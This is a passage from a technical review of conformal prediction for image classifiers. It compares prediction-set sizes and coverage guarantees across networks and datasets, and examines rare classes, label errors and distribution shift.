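| DeiT-S | 81.3% | 1.42 | 90.53 | 2.09 |
| ViT-S | 81.3% | 1.37 | 4.53 | 1.72 |
| DeiT-B | 83.8% | 1.24 | 11.59 | 1.59 |
| ViT-B | 84.6% | 1.19 | 4.64 | 1.54 |

With THR, the average set size fell steadily as accuracy rose, from 2.05 labels for ResNet-50 to 1.19 for ViT-B. The minimum average is 0.90, so a better score could remove at most 0.29 labels per image with ViT-B, compared with 1.15 with ResNet-50. APS didn't follow this pattern. DeiT-S and ViT-S have the same accuracy, but the APS sets were 20 times as large with DeiT-S. The two networks differ mainly in how they were trained, which evidently changes the small probabilities that APS adds up.

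Many image classifiers now start from a foundation model, a network trained on a very large general dataset and then adapted to a specific task. Fillioux, Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues (2024), in *Are foundation models for computer vision good conformal predictors?*, tested 17 of them on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. They added a trained final layer to each and applied THR, APS and RAPS. More accurate models tended to give smaller sets with all three scores. In the DINOv2 family, which is trained on unlabeled images, the smallest network's sets averaged 1.87 labels on ImageNet with THR at a 90% target, and the largest network's averaged 1.18.

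Fillioux and colleagues also tested whether foundation models give smaller sets than conventionally trained networks. They compared three foundation models with a ViT-B trained on ImageNet's labels, all with accuracies between 72% and 76%. With APS, the conventional network's sets averaged 38.8 labels, while those of the foundation models averaged between 9.4 and 10.0. They conclude that foundation models suit conformal prediction better. But with THR the conventional network had the smallest sets of the four, at 2.36 labels, so the advantage depends on the score.

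*Conformal Prediction for Zero-Shot Models* (Silva-Rodríguez, Ben Ayed and Dolz, 2025) tests CLIP, without any training on the task, on 15 datasets that have between 10 and 1,000 classes. It uses half of each test set for calibration and repeats the experiment with 20 random splits. The table shows the averages over the 15 datasets.

| CLIP version | Top-1 accuracy | Score | Set size at 90% | Set size at 95% |
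|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 54.7% | THR | 10.8 | 19.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 54.7% | APS | 16.4 | 26.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | 63.8% | THR | 5.5 | 10.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | 63.8% | APS | 9.9 | 16.9 |

Raising the target from 90% to 95% increased the average set size by 60% to 90%. These averages cover very different datasets, so a few difficult ones with many classes could account for much of the increase.

Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues then reduced the set sizes with a method that needs no further training. It adjusts CLIP's outputs for all calibration and test images together, until each class appears about as often in the predictions as in the calibration labels. With the ViT-B/16 version and THR, this lowered the average set size from 5.5 labels to 4.4 at a 90% target. Treating all classes as equally common lowered it only to 5.3, so most of the gain came from using the class frequencies.

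Fillioux and colleagues tested CLIP on 11 datasets and found that adapting it with 16 labelled images per class reduced the average THR prediction set from 5.3 labels to about 2.1. A conformal method that works well on zero-shot CLIP might therefore add little once a user has adapted the network.

### Choosing the error rate

The coverage target affects set sizes even more than the network does. Kasa and Taylor's prediction sets for ImageNet averaged 2.05 labels with an ordinary ResNet-50 when they aimed to include the recorded label for 90% of images. With a 99% target and a ResNet-50 whose final layer had been retrained, the average was 32.2 labels.

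They also tried conformal training, which simulates the calibration step while the network learns and penalises large sets. It reduced the average set size at the 99% target from 32.2 labels to 29.9, but top-1 accuracy fell from 76.9% to 72.4%. The smaller sets are not worth the lost accuracy for anyone who also uses the network's single best guess.

Reporting a single target error rate also lets researchers pick the one at which their method looks best. One remedy is to plot the average set size for every error rate, as Boman did for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. This takes little computation because the scores don't depend on the error rate α, so researchers can run the network once, save the scores and recalculate only the threshold for each α. Users can then find the set size at the error rate they need.

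For papers that need a single error level α, Boman suggests half of the network's top-1 error rate. A ResNet-50 that is wrong on 23.9% of ImageNet images would then have a coverage target of about 88%, and a vision transformer that is wrong on 2.3% of CIFAR-10 images a target of nearly 99%. This prevents saturation, because the prediction sets have to include the correct label for half of the images that the network gets wrong.

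The rule works well for comparing scores on one network but badly for comparing networks. It would set a target of 92.3% for the ViT-B in Kasa and Taylor's table and 88.1% for the ResNet-50, so the better network would lose some of its advantage. The rule also ignores the error rate that is acceptable in the application, which for a clinic might be 5% whichever network it uses.

The benchmark uses the average set size over many error rates, as described earlier. For the ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the best score averaged 7.6 labels and APS averaged 15.5. Both are far above the 2.05 labels for THR at a 90% target in Kasa and Taylor's test. More than half of the range lies above an error rate of 10%, where good sets have about two labels or fewer, so the stricter targets must account for most of the average. A score can therefore do well on this measure without being the best choice for a user who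 needs 90% coverage.

The benchmark used 40,000 ImageNet images for calibration and 10,000 for testing, with 100 random splits. For both ResNets, the best score was one that estimates how far the network's internal features would have to move before it predicted a given label. For a vision transformer and an EfficientNet, the best score compared an image's softmax outputs with the average outputs of calibration images in each class. On the vision transformer, this score produced prediction sets averaging 6.9 labels, compared with 11.4 for RAPS and 25.8 for APS. A ranking of scores on ResNets may therefore not hold for other architectures.

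Two choices weaken the comparison with older methods. RAPS and SAPS used one fixed, untuned penalty throughout. The ResNet-50 results also leave out THR, the simplest score, which had the smallest sets in Angelopoulos and colleagues' comparison of nine networks, so they do not show that the new scores improve on it. The benchmark also found an easy improvement to APS. Replacing its random element with a small constant cut the average set from 20.9 labels to 15.5 for ResNet-50 and from 49.0 to 26.2 for EfficientNet.

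### When measured coverage is worth reporting

Boman argues that measuring coverage only checks the code. This is right for scores that don't use the calibration images, but some newer methods do use them. In the benchmark, the class averages come from the calibration set. The method leaves each calibration image out of its own class average to avoid comparing the image with itself, but it has no such step for a new image. It therefore treats the two kinds of image slightly differently, and only a measurement can show whether the difference matters.

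Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues also tested TransCLIP, an existing method that adapts CLIP's predictions using the calibration and test images together. With a 90% target, coverage averaged 89.2% over the 15 collections with both THR and APS, and 89.9% with RAPS, which is practically at the target. The shortfall with THR and APS would not have been visible from set sizes alone.

### Why published set sizes are hard to compare

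For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet at a 90% target, Angelopoulos and colleagues reported an average RAPS set of 2.57 labels in 2020, while Kasa and Taylor reported 3.78 in 2023. If a new method averaged 3.0 labels, its sets would be 17% larger than those reported in 2020 and 21% smaller than those reported in 2023. The table compares these two tests, as well as the ViT-B results of Kasa and Taylor (2023) and of Fillioux and colleagues (2024).

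| Network and test | Top-1 accuracy | THR | APS | RAPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 2020 | 76.1% | 2.05 | 12.3 | 2.57 |
| ResNet-50, 2023 | 76.1% | 2.05 | 9.06 | 3.78 |
| ViT-B, 2023 | 84.6% | 1.19 | 4.64 | 1.54 |
| ViT-B, 2024 | 76.1% | 2.36 | 38.75 | 4.46 |

The two ResNet-50s have the same accuracy and the same THR set size, so they are probably the same network. Their RAPS results differ because Angelopoulos and colleagues tuned the penalty on separate images, while Kasa and Taylor gave all their ResNets a light penalty of λ = 0.01 that applied only after the fifth label.

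APS has no penalty, so its results must differ for another reason, most likely temperature scaling. Angelopoulos and colleagues used temperature scaling, which tends to make APS sets larger for ResNets. Kasa and Taylor's APS sets for a ResNet-152 averaged 6.37 labels, almost the same as the 6.34 that Dabah and Tirer measured without temperature scaling.

The two ViT-Bs have the same architecture but different trained weights, and their accuracies differ by more than eight points. Readers given only the name "ViT-B" might attribute a difference between the networks to the conformal method. THR is useful for checking this because it has no penalty to tune and temperature scaling barely affects it. If two papers report different THR set sizes for the same network at the same coverage target, they probably used different weights.

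A method's results can also depend on settings that its name doesn't specify. Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues set the RAPS penalty to λ = 0.001 to avoid using labelled images for tuning, so even the label ranked 101st gets a penalty of only 0.1. With the ViT-B/16 version of CLIP and a 90% target, their RAPS sets averaged 8.1 labels, compared with 9.9 for APS and 5.5 for THR. These results don't show how well RAPS would do with a tuned penalty.

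### What a 99% target means when labels are wrong

Coverage is how often a set contains the recorded label, whether or not that label is correct. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled the ImageNet validation set and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong. One photograph labelled "pier" shows a suspension bridge and a cliff. Another, labelled "Saharan horned viper", shows a sidewinder, which looks almost identical to non-experts.

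If 12 labels in every 100 are wrong, a method with 99% coverage has to include the wrong label for at least 11 of those 12 images. At 95% coverage it has to do so for at least 7, and at 90% for at least 2. So some of the extra labels at strict targets reproduce the annotators' mistakes. The published set sizes don't show how many, because networks can learn to make the same mistakes. A network that always named something in the picture could match at most about 88% of the recorded labels. CoCa matches 91.0%, so it must repeat the wrong label on at least about 3% of the images.

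The guarantee is weaker for a user who cares about what is in the photograph. Coverage of 99% guarantees that the set contains a correct label for only about 87% of images, because the recorded label might be wrong for the other 12% covered. The real figure is probably higher, since a set with a wrong recorded label often contains a correct one too, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

In another 3.8% of the photographs, Volkov and colleagues found no object from any of the 1,000 classes.

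Some of these images may also be among the 12% with wrong labels. They have no right answer, but a method with 99% coverage still has to include the recorded label for most of them, which amounts to at least 2.8% of all images.

Photographs with several valid labels cause a different problem. Volkov and colleagues found more than one valid label in 33.3% of the images. One picture recorded as "computer mouse" also shows a keyboard, its space bar, a desk, a mobile phone, a hooded sweatshirt, a T-shirt and a window shade, all of which are ImageNet classes. The recorded label often depends on the search term used to find the photograph, and the network doesn't have that term. A prediction set containing only "desk" and "computer keyboard" would count as a miss, while a set with all eight labels would look imprecise even though every label is correct.

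Revised labels also change which targets are saturated. Peychev, Müller and colleagues note in *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* that leading models exceed 95% accuracy on earlier sets of corrected labels, so predicting one label per image would meet a 95% target on those sets. The newer labels from Volkov and colleagues raise the accuracy of conventionally trained networks by at most 1.2 points, and a gain of that size would still leave CoCa below 95%.

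The new labels are also provisional. Seven annotators without specialist training produced them with suggestions from AI models, and a second round of checking is still under way. Anyone who calibrates on them must decide what a prediction set has to contain when a photograph has several valid labels. For the picture of the computer mouse, one label is enough if any valid label counts, but the set needs at least eight if it has to include them all.

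## Does the guarantee hold for hard images and rare classes?

A 90% coverage guarantee allows the misses to fall mostly on one kind of image. Suppose that 90% of a clinic's photographs show common skin conditions and 10% show rare ones. If the prediction sets contain the recorded condition for 94.4% of the common cases but only 50% of the rare ones, the overall coverage is

0.9 × 94.4% + 0.1 × 50% = 90%.

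More calibration images would not help, because they only bring the overall coverage closer to 90%. Someone with a rare condition would still get a set that is wrong half the time. Coverage within a subgroup is called conditional coverage. The subgroup can be a class, as here, or a kind of image, such as blurred photographs. The two cases need different methods, because a user can see that a photograph is blurred but doesn't know its class in advance.

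### Why no method can guarantee coverage for every image

Ideally, every photograph would have its own 90% guarantee. Without assumptions about the data, no method can provide this unless its prediction sets are too large to be useful. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) traces this result to proofs published from 2012 onwards.

Suppose that a photograph of a fox squirrel, together with all the photographs almost exactly like it, makes up a billionth of all images. A calibration set of 20,000 images has a chance of about 1 in 50,000 of containing any of them. Suppose also that a second source of images is identical, except that every photograph in this group is labeled "weasel". Calibration sets from the two sources will almost always look the same, so the method will treat the photograph the same way. To keep a 90% guarantee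 for this group under both sources, it has to include "fox squirrel" and "weasel" with a probability of about 90% each. The same argument applies to the other 998 ImageNet labels, so the prediction set for this photograph must contain about 900 labels on average.

Coverage of 90% for each individual image is easy to achieve. The procedure mentioned earlier does so by returning every label with probability 90% and the empty set otherwise.

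The argument doesn't apply to groups that the user fixes in advance and make up a reasonable share of the images. The user can calibrate separately within each group, and the ordinary coverage theorem then holds for each one. At a 90% target, a group needs at least nine calibration images before its threshold can exclude any label.

### Coverage in short and long sets

Angelopoulos and colleagues used the size of an image's prediction set as a stand-in for its difficulty, because no one can define the group of hard images in advance. If coverage were 90% for every image, it would also be 90% among images whose sets contain one label, among those whose sets contain two or three, and so on. Their measure, the size-stratified coverage violation, is the largest gap between the target coverage and the actual coverage in any of these groups.

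The table shows their results for RAPS, the score that penalises labels far down the list, with a ResNet-152 on 20,000 ImageNet images. The penalty began after the fifth label, and λ is its strength. Each cell gives the coverage, with the number of images in brackets. Overall coverage was 90% in every column.

| Labels in the set | λ = 0 (APS) | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 88% (11,627) | 89% (11,225) | 92% (10,476) | 93% (10,027) |
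| 2 to 3 | 91% (3,687) | 92% (3,741) | 93% (3,845) | 94% (3,922) |
| 4 to 6 | 91% (1,239) | 92% (1,706) | 89% (4,221) | 83% (6,051) |
| 7 to 10 | 93% (688) | 91% (1,314) | 71% (1,436) | no images |
| 11 to 100 | 94% (2,207) | 86% (2,014) | 59% (22) | no images |
| 101 to 1,000 | 97% (552) | no images | no images | no images |

Without a penalty, coverage was slightly too low for easy images and too high for hard ones. With λ = 0.1, the pattern reversed, and sets of 7 to 10 labels contained the recorded label only 71% of the time. The average set had 3.9 labels with λ = 0.01 and about one fewer with λ = 0.1. Choosing the penalty that gives the smallest average set can therefore shift errors to the hard images.

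The largest gap in the column for λ = 1 is 7 points, the same as for APS, but this figure understates how often the method fails on hard images. The penalty cuts every set off at five labels, so the method misses every image whose recorded label ranks sixth or lower. With ResNet-152, these are about 6% of all images and more than half of the errors. The measure doesn't reveal them because it averages them with thousands of easier images in the same row. If every set had the same length, the violation would be zero, even though set length wouldn't depend on difficulty at all.

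Angelopoulos and colleagues also tuned the penalty to make this violation as small as possible. At a 90% target, it fell from 7.0 points with APS to 4.1 with RAPS for ResNet-152, and from 7.0 to 3.0 for ResNet-50. They tried only very light penalties, and the more even coverage came with larger sets. In their table for ResNet-152, a penalty of λ = 0.001 after the fifth label gave 7.2 labels per set, compared with 2.5 for λ = 1.

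They argue, however, that equal coverage for every image is a poor goal for photographs. If a picture fully determines its label, a perfect classifier could always return the right answer. To cover each image exactly 90% of the time, it would have to return an empty set at random for one image in ten. They suggest asking for at least 90% coverage at every set size instead. This is a good argument against requiring exact coverage, but it doesn't justify coverage below the target, which is what the patient with the rare condition would complain about.

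### Ten images out of 17,778

In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Reliable and Explainable Medical Image Classification*, Octadion, Yudistira and Muflikhah (2026) applied the same measure to OrganAMNIST, a collection of small CT images of 11 abdominal organs. They used a ResNet-18 network and a 90% coverage target. RAPS, tuned for the smallest average set size, had 93% coverage overall but only 60% among images with more than one label in their set. With temperature scaling, coverage among such images was 40%. Octadion and colleagues call this a safety gap that appears exactly when diagnostic uncertainty is highest.

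Both percentages come from only 10 of the 17,778 test images. The sets contained the correct label for six of them in one case and four in the other, giving 95% Clopper-Pearson intervals of 26% to 88% and 12% to 74%. The network's top label was right on 93.2% of the images, so the test was saturated, and RAPS returned a single label for practically every image. The ten longer sets account for only a few errors. The other 1,200 or so were among the single-label sets, where coverage was 93% and the measure showed no problem.

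Breaking coverage down by organ gives much stronger evidence of a hidden failure. Nearly all sets contained a single label, so an organ's coverage was practically the share of its images that the network classified correctly. Coverage for the right kidney was 78.4% across 1,965 images, because the network often confused the two kidneys.

Octadion and colleagues address this problem by choosing the RAPS penalty that minimises the largest coverage gap across set sizes. Overall coverage rose to 95.7%, with at least 94% at every set size, and the average set grew from 1.00 to 1.09 labels. In their robustness checks, the procedure always chose a penalty of zero, which reduces RAPS to APS.

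### Rare plants

PlantNet-300K contains photographs of 1,081 plant species, and 80% of the species account for only 11% of the images. Such collections are called long-tailed. Kasa and Taylor calibrated on 31,118 of the photographs and tested on another 31,118, with a 90% target. The table shows their results for a ResNet-152. The "average over species" counts every species equally.

| Thresholds | Score | Overall coverage | Average over species | Species below 90% | Average set size |
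|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One for all | THR | 89.9% | 50.5% | 72% | 1.5 |
| One for all | RAPS | 90.0% | 61.0% | 62% | 2.2 |
| One for all | APS | 90.0% | 64.8% | 57% | 3.7 |
| One per species | THR | 92.0% | 67.6% | 43% | 12.7 |
| One per species | RAPS | 97.8% | 80.2% | 25% | 25.1 |
| One per species | APS | 99.8% | 98.3% | 2% | 643.5 |

With the plain THR score, coverage was on target overall but averaged only 50.5% across species. This gap begins with the network's own accuracy, which was 80.8% over all photographs but only 36.8% when every species counts equally. APS had better average coverage across species because it produced larger sets for rare plants. With a ViT-B network, APS sets averaged 12.4 labels over all photographs but 98.5 when every species counts equally.

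Separate thresholds with APS left only 2% of species below the target, but the average set contained about 60% of all the species in the collection. That is about 640 candidates, too many to be useful for identifying a plant. RAPS sets averaged only 25 labels, but a quarter of the species remained below the target.

The counts of species below 90% are noisy. If the test set has the same proportions as the whole collection, the rare species have about four test photographs each, and a single miss among four puts the measured coverage at 75%. A species whose true coverage is 95% would still fall below 90% in 19% of such tests. The average over species is more reliable because these errors mostly cancel. With 1,081 species, chance should typically move the average by no more than about 1.5 points, so it does not explain the figure of 50.5%.

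The 67.6% for THR with separate thresholds is puzzling because the theorem guarantees an expected coverage of at least 90% for each species. Kasa and Taylor partly blame the small calibration and test sets, which make coverage vary widely between species, but most of that variation should average out. The cause may be how the software treated species with fewer than nine calibration images. The theorem requires every prediction set to include the labels of these species. If the software instead used each one's worst calibration score as its threshold, a species with one calibration image would have an expected coverage of only about 50%, and one with four about 80%.

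Kasa and Taylor also ran tests on iNaturalist-2018, which has 8,142 species. Its training images are long-tailed, but every species is equally common among the images they used for calibration and testing. Only 13% to 14% of the species fell below the coverage target. The share was about the same for ResNet-152 and the more accurate DeiT-B, even though THR sets averaged 16.4 labels for ResNet-152 and 2.8 for DeiT-B.

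This looks much better than PlantNet, but the public validation set has only three photographs per species. If Kasa and Taylor split that set in half, most species had one or two test photographs. Measured coverage would then fall below 90% by chance for about 14% of species, even if true coverage were exactly 90% for every species. The result is therefore not evidence for or against even coverage across species.

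### Sharing calibration images between classes

Clustered conformal prediction, a method from 2023, is a compromise between using one threshold for all classes and a separate one for each class. It summarises each class's calibration scores by a few quantiles, groups classes with similar quantiles, and computes one threshold per group from the group's pooled images. If all classes in a group have the same score distribution, each gets the target coverage. Otherwise the guarantee applies only to the group as a whole.

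Ding, Fermanian and Salmon (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification*, note that very rare classes have too few images to be assigned to a group, so they get the ordinary threshold. The method therefore helps these classes least, even though they need it most. Ding and colleagues propose two alternatives.

One is a new score, the prevalence-adjusted softmax, which divides a label's softmax output by that label's share of the training images. Suppose the network gives 0.60 to a species that makes up 5% of the training images and 0.02 to one that makes up 0.01%. The adjusted values are 12 and 200, so the rare species enters the set first. Ding and colleagues proved that if the outputs and shares were exact, no other rule would give higher average coverage over classes for the same average set size. The marginal guarantee stays at 90%, because only the score changes. A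 botanist can also give extra weight to threatened species, most of which are rare in PlantNet. The score improves only the average coverage over classes, so a few classes may still have poor coverage.

The alternative keeps the ordinary score and, for each class, averages the threshold for all images with the class's own. If the common THR threshold is 0.88 and a class has too few images for its own threshold, the method uses 1 as the class's threshold. Equal weights then give 0.94, so the label enters the set if its softmax output is at least 0.06, instead of 0.12. The user can change the weights to move gradually from small sets to even coverage across classes.

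Averaging two thresholds weakens the guarantee, however. A score above the average must be above at least one of the thresholds. It exceeds each threshold with probability at most α, so the error rate can reach almost 2α. A 90% target therefore guarantees only 80% coverage, although Ding and colleagues found coverage close to the target in practice.

*Conformal Prediction Meets Long-tail Classification* (Liu, Huang and Ong, 2025) penalises common labels instead. The penalty grows with a label's rank and with how common its class is. Common labels far down the list drop out, so the threshold has to rise to keep coverage at 90%, and the higher threshold lets in rare labels. The table gives the results on a strongly imbalanced subset of ImageNet with a 90% target. The "gap" is the class coverage gap, the average distance between a class's coverage and the target, in percentage points.

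| Method | THR: gap | THR: set size | APS: gap | APS: set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | 18.9 | 15.3 | 19.0 | 35.6 |
| Clustered | 17.8 | 16.2 | 17.8 | 37.5 |
| Penalty on common labels | 16.0 | 37.6 | 15.9 | 36.5 |
| One threshold per class | 10.0 | 942.5 | 10.0 | 944.5 |

The penalty reduced the gap by about three points with APS and added one label to the prediction set. A similar reduction with THR more than doubled the set size, so Liu and colleagues' description of the increase as modest fits only some of their results.

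The last row shows a weakness of the class coverage gap, which counts coverage above the target as just as bad as coverage below it. A method that returned all 1,000 labels would have a gap of exactly 10 points, smaller than that of every useful method in the table. The test set also had only 2,453 images for 1,000 classes. With two or three images per class, a method with exactly 90% coverage in every class would still show a gap of about 15 points by chance, so most of the gap in the upper rows could be noise.

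Larger groups give clearer results. Liu and colleagues divided the classes into common ones, which together make up half of the images, and rare ones. With THR and a single threshold, coverage in the two halves differed by 7.5 points. A version of the penalty that applies equally to all common labels reduced the difference to 1.2 points but increased the average set from 15.4 labels to 17.9. Someone who mainly wants to protect rare classes as a group has little need for a new score, because using two thresholds, one for each half, reduced the difference to 2.0 points with an average of 17.2 labels and guarantees coverage for each half.

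In *Cluster Frequency Conformal Prediction for Local Coverage*, Lavi, Shapira and Rappoport (2026) group images instead of classes. Their method clusters images by the network's internal features, counts how often each label occurs among the calibration images in each cluster, and blends these frequencies with the network's softmax outputs. A photograph from a cluster with many squirrels and many marmots will get a substantial probability for both, even if the network alone assigns nearly all the probability to squirrel. A separate part of the calibration set determines the threshold, so the marginal guarantee still holds.

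On ImageNet at a 90% target, 50.8% of classes reached the target with this method and the THR score, compared with 49.9% for ordinary split conformal prediction. The sets averaged 1.9 and 1.8 labels, respectively. With APS, the share rose from 65.5% to 67.2%, and the average set shrank from 35.2 labels to 15.1. The share rose more on CIFAR-100 with THR, from 51.6% to 59.2%, with almost no change in set size. In the ImageNet test with THR, neither clustered thresholds nor separate thresholds per class raised the share, which was about 49% with either, and the sets grew to 3.3 and 3.9 labels, respectively.

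With 25 test images per class, a class whose true coverage is exactly 90% will fall short of the target 46% of the time. Even a method with exactly 90% coverage in every class would therefore score only about 54%, so a share near 50% is less alarming than it sounds. The share also doesn't measure how far the other classes fall short. Lavi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can raise the number of well-covered classes and still leave a few unusual ones with worse coverage than other methods would.

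### Detecting a hidden failure

Braun and colleagues compared measures of conditional coverage on artificial data for which they knew the right answer. The task was to predict a number from eight inputs, only one of which mattered. In one version, ordinary conformal prediction gave every case an interval of the same width, although some outcomes were much more variable than others. Coverage differed from 90% by 9.8 points on average. In the other version, they used the true distribution to build intervals with 90% coverage everywhere. The table shows the results for four measures with 1,500 test cases.

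| Measure | Uneven coverage | 90% everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage gap between clusters | 1.6 points | 1.4 points |
| Worst-slab coverage | 74% | 79% |
| Size-stratified violation | 0.4 points | 1.3 points |
| Classifier-based test (ERT) | 9.1 points | −0.5 points |

The coverage gap here is calculated the same way as for classes, but over clusters of similar inputs. This gap did not reveal the failure because clustering on eight inputs mixes well-covered cases with badly covered ones. The size-stratified measure did not reveal it because all the intervals had the same width.

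Worst-slab coverage had the opposite problem and indicated a failure in both versions. It is calculated by cutting slices through the input space in many random directions and taking the lowest coverage in any slice above a minimum size. With so many slices, one will have low coverage by chance. The measure was still unreliable with 50,000 test cases.

ERT, short for "excess risk of the target coverage", trains a second classifier to predict from the input whether the prediction set will contain the right answer. If coverage is 90% everywhere, no classifier can do better than to answer "90%" every time. In the version that Braun and colleagues recommend, the second classifier sorts test cases it was not trained on into those where it expects coverage above 90% and those where it expects less. The measure adds the excess in one group to the shortfall in the other, weighted by their sizes.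 In the clinic's case, a classifier that could tell rare conditions from common ones would give

0.9 × 4.4 + 0.1 × 40 = 8 points.

Apart from sampling error, ERT never overestimates how uneven coverage is, because a classifier that misses some of the weak spots lowers the result. A value near zero therefore doesn't prove that coverage is even. The choice of classifier strongly affects the result. On eight real datasets of numerical and categorical records, a fast decision-tree method detected about twice as much uneven coverage as clustering did. Braun and colleagues did not test images, but they suggest using a strong image classifier or applying a simpler one to a network's internal features.

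Jang and Lee (2026), in *Quantifying and Improving Adaptivity in Conformal Prediction through Input Transformations*, developed a test for images. They add random noise to a photograph and count it as easy if the network's outputs hardly change. They then sort the test images by difficulty and divide them into 50 groups of equal size, which avoids groups with only ten images. With 20,000 ImageNet test images, each group has 400, and chance alone produces a largest gap of roughly 4 points.

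The table shows the largest gap between a group's coverage and the 90% target, in percentage points. In the last column, each difficulty group has its own THR threshold.

| Network | Top-1 accuracy | THR | APS | RAPS | THR by difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 69.9% | 19.2 | 4.0 | 5.5 | 6.0 |
| ResNet152 | 82.3% | 24.3 | 6.0 | 27.3 | 5.2 |
| ViT-L-16 | 88.2% | 46.3 | 7.5 | 18.0 | 4.2 |
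| ViT-H-14 | 88.5% | 43.0 | 4.3 | 16.0 | 4.3 |
| Average of nine networks | | 30.4 | 6.5 | 15.5 | 5.0 |

THR gives the shortest sets and by far the most uneven coverage. With ViT-L-16, it covered only about 44% of the images in the worst group. The gap was larger for the more accurate networks, probably because a network that is right on 88% of images needs few second labels to reach 90% coverage, so most of its mistakes, which are concentrated in the hard images, go uncorrected. Raising the target to 95% reduced THR's average gap from 30.4 points to 11.9. A user with an accurate network can therefore protect hard images to some extent by setting a higher coverage target, but the sets will be longer overall.

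Jang and Lee also measure how closely the average set size in each group follows the average rank of the recorded label. In 24 of 36 combinations of network and method, this was the best of five measures at predicting how often harder samples of images got larger sets. The size-stratified violation was never the best. The comparison favours their measure because it uses the same ranks and set sizes as the property it has to predict. Its value also falls as networks improve, because a very accurate network ranks the recorded label first in nearly every group. For THR with thresholds by difficulty, it fell from 0.93 with ResNet18 to 0.63 with ViT-H-14. The measure can therefore be used to compare methods on the same network, but not to compare networks.

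Using a separate threshold for each difficulty group brought the largest gap close to what chance would produce. The sets were larger than those of ordinary THR but similar in size to those of most other methods. The grouping uses only the image, not its label, so the method can place a new photograph in a group and apply that group's threshold. The 90% guarantee then holds within each group, provided the group boundaries come from images not used to set the thresholds. The method requires extra runs of the network on noisy copies of every photograph. Its guarantee holds for each difficulty group but not for each species, so a rare species could still have low coverage within every group.

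## What happens to the guarantee when the images change?

All the guarantees so far assume that new images come from the same source as the calibration images. A clinic that buys a different camera, or starts to see different patients, no longer meets this condition, even if it keeps the same network and threshold.

### The step of the proof that fails

The proof of coverage relies on exchangeability, which makes the new image equally likely to take any place in the ranking of scores. This no longer holds when the images change. If the calibration photographs are clear and the new one is foggy, its recorded label will probably score worse than those of most calibration photographs, so the chance that it lands among the worst tenth is more than 10%.

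Coverage becomes the share of new images whose recorded label still meets the old threshold, and the theorem sets no lower limit on that share. More calibration images of the old kind don't help, because they only estimate the old threshold more precisely. The accuracy intervals and error limits for single answers fail for the same reason.

*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (Correia and Louizos, 2025) shows that coverage can't fall by more than the total variation distance between the distributions of the old and new scores. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. If a fault in the new camera affects only 3% of photographs, coverage falls by at most 3 percentage points. But users rarely know this distance.

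The individual images don't have to look any different. In the earlier example of a clinic, the sets covered 94.4% of common skin conditions and 50% of rare ones. If the share of rare conditions rises from 10% to 30%, overall coverage falls from 90% to

0.7 × 94.4% + 0.3 × 50% = 81%.

*Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) shows this effect by resampling a medical test set to change how often each label occurs. Coverage fell below the target even though the images came from the same collection.

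### Four altered versions of ImageNet

Researchers mostly study such changes with four test sets that share labels with ImageNet.

| Test set | Images | Classes | Difference from ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 10,000 | 1,000 | New photographs, collected by following the original procedure closely |
| ImageNet-C | 50,000 per corruption and level | 1,000 | The validation photographs with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, at five levels |
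| ImageNet-R | 30,000 | 200 | Drawings, cartoons and other renditions |
| ImageNet-A | 7,500 | 200 | Unaltered photographs, chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassifies them |

ImageNet-V2 is the mildest of these tests because it was designed to reproduce the original ImageNet test set. ImageNet-A consists of images that ResNet-50 misclassified, so its results are more informative for other networks.

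### Recalibrating or keeping the old threshold

In published tests on ImageNet-V2, whether the guarantee held depended on where the threshold came from. Angelopoulos and colleagues found that it held, while Kasa and Taylor found that it did not.

Angelopoulos and colleagues calibrated on 5,000 images from ImageNet-V2 and tested on another 5,000. The two halves are exchangeable, so the theorem applies even though the network was trained on the original ImageNet. Coverage for ResNet-152 was 90.0%, although its top-1 accuracy fell from 78.3% on the original ImageNet to 67.0%. Larger sets made up for the lower accuracy, with the average growing from 2.11 labels to 5.69 for RAPS and from 10.4 to 27.2 for APS.

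Kasa and Taylor set their threshold on ordinary ImageNet and used it unchanged on ImageNet-V2. With the THR score, coverage for ResNet-152 fell to 81.5%, so the sets missed the recorded label almost twice as often as the user had allowed. The average set grew only from 1.79 labels to 2.08. At a 99% target, coverage for a ResNet-50 fell to 97%, which triples the error rate. Conformal training, which had reduced the set size on ordinary images, made no difference to this drop in coverage.

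Testing with a fixed threshold matters more for a system that will run unattended, because it shows what happens when nobody notices that the images have changed. Testing with recalibration shows what must be given up to keep the guarantee when someone does notice and can label several thousand new images.

### Coverage with a threshold from ordinary ImageNet

The table shows the coverage that Kasa and Taylor measured with the THR score and a 90% target. The six networks are the ones they tested on ordinary ImageNet. The four corruption columns are averages over the five levels. For ViT-S under changed brightness, the table uses the mean of the five published values, because the published average (86.9%) doesn't match them.

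| Network | V2 | Brightness | Contrast | Noise | Motion blur | R | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 80.9% | 82.7% | 51.2% | 48.5% | 52.8% | 50.4% | 2.9% |
| ResNet-152 | 81.5% | 84.2% | 52.8% | 57.3% | 60.9% | 53.4% | 17.6% |
| DeiT-S | 81.1% | 86.0% | 79.5% | 72.7% | 66.4% | 50.8% | 39.6% |
| DeiT-B | 81.3% | 86.2% | 76.5% | 75.6% | 70.6% | 55.4% | 46.9% |
| ViT-S | 80.7% | 85.0% | 62.6% | 67.7% | 68.7% | 51.6% | 37.5% |
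| ViT-B | 80.5% | 85.6% | 68.2% | 72.8% | 71.8% | 58.1% | 48.6% |

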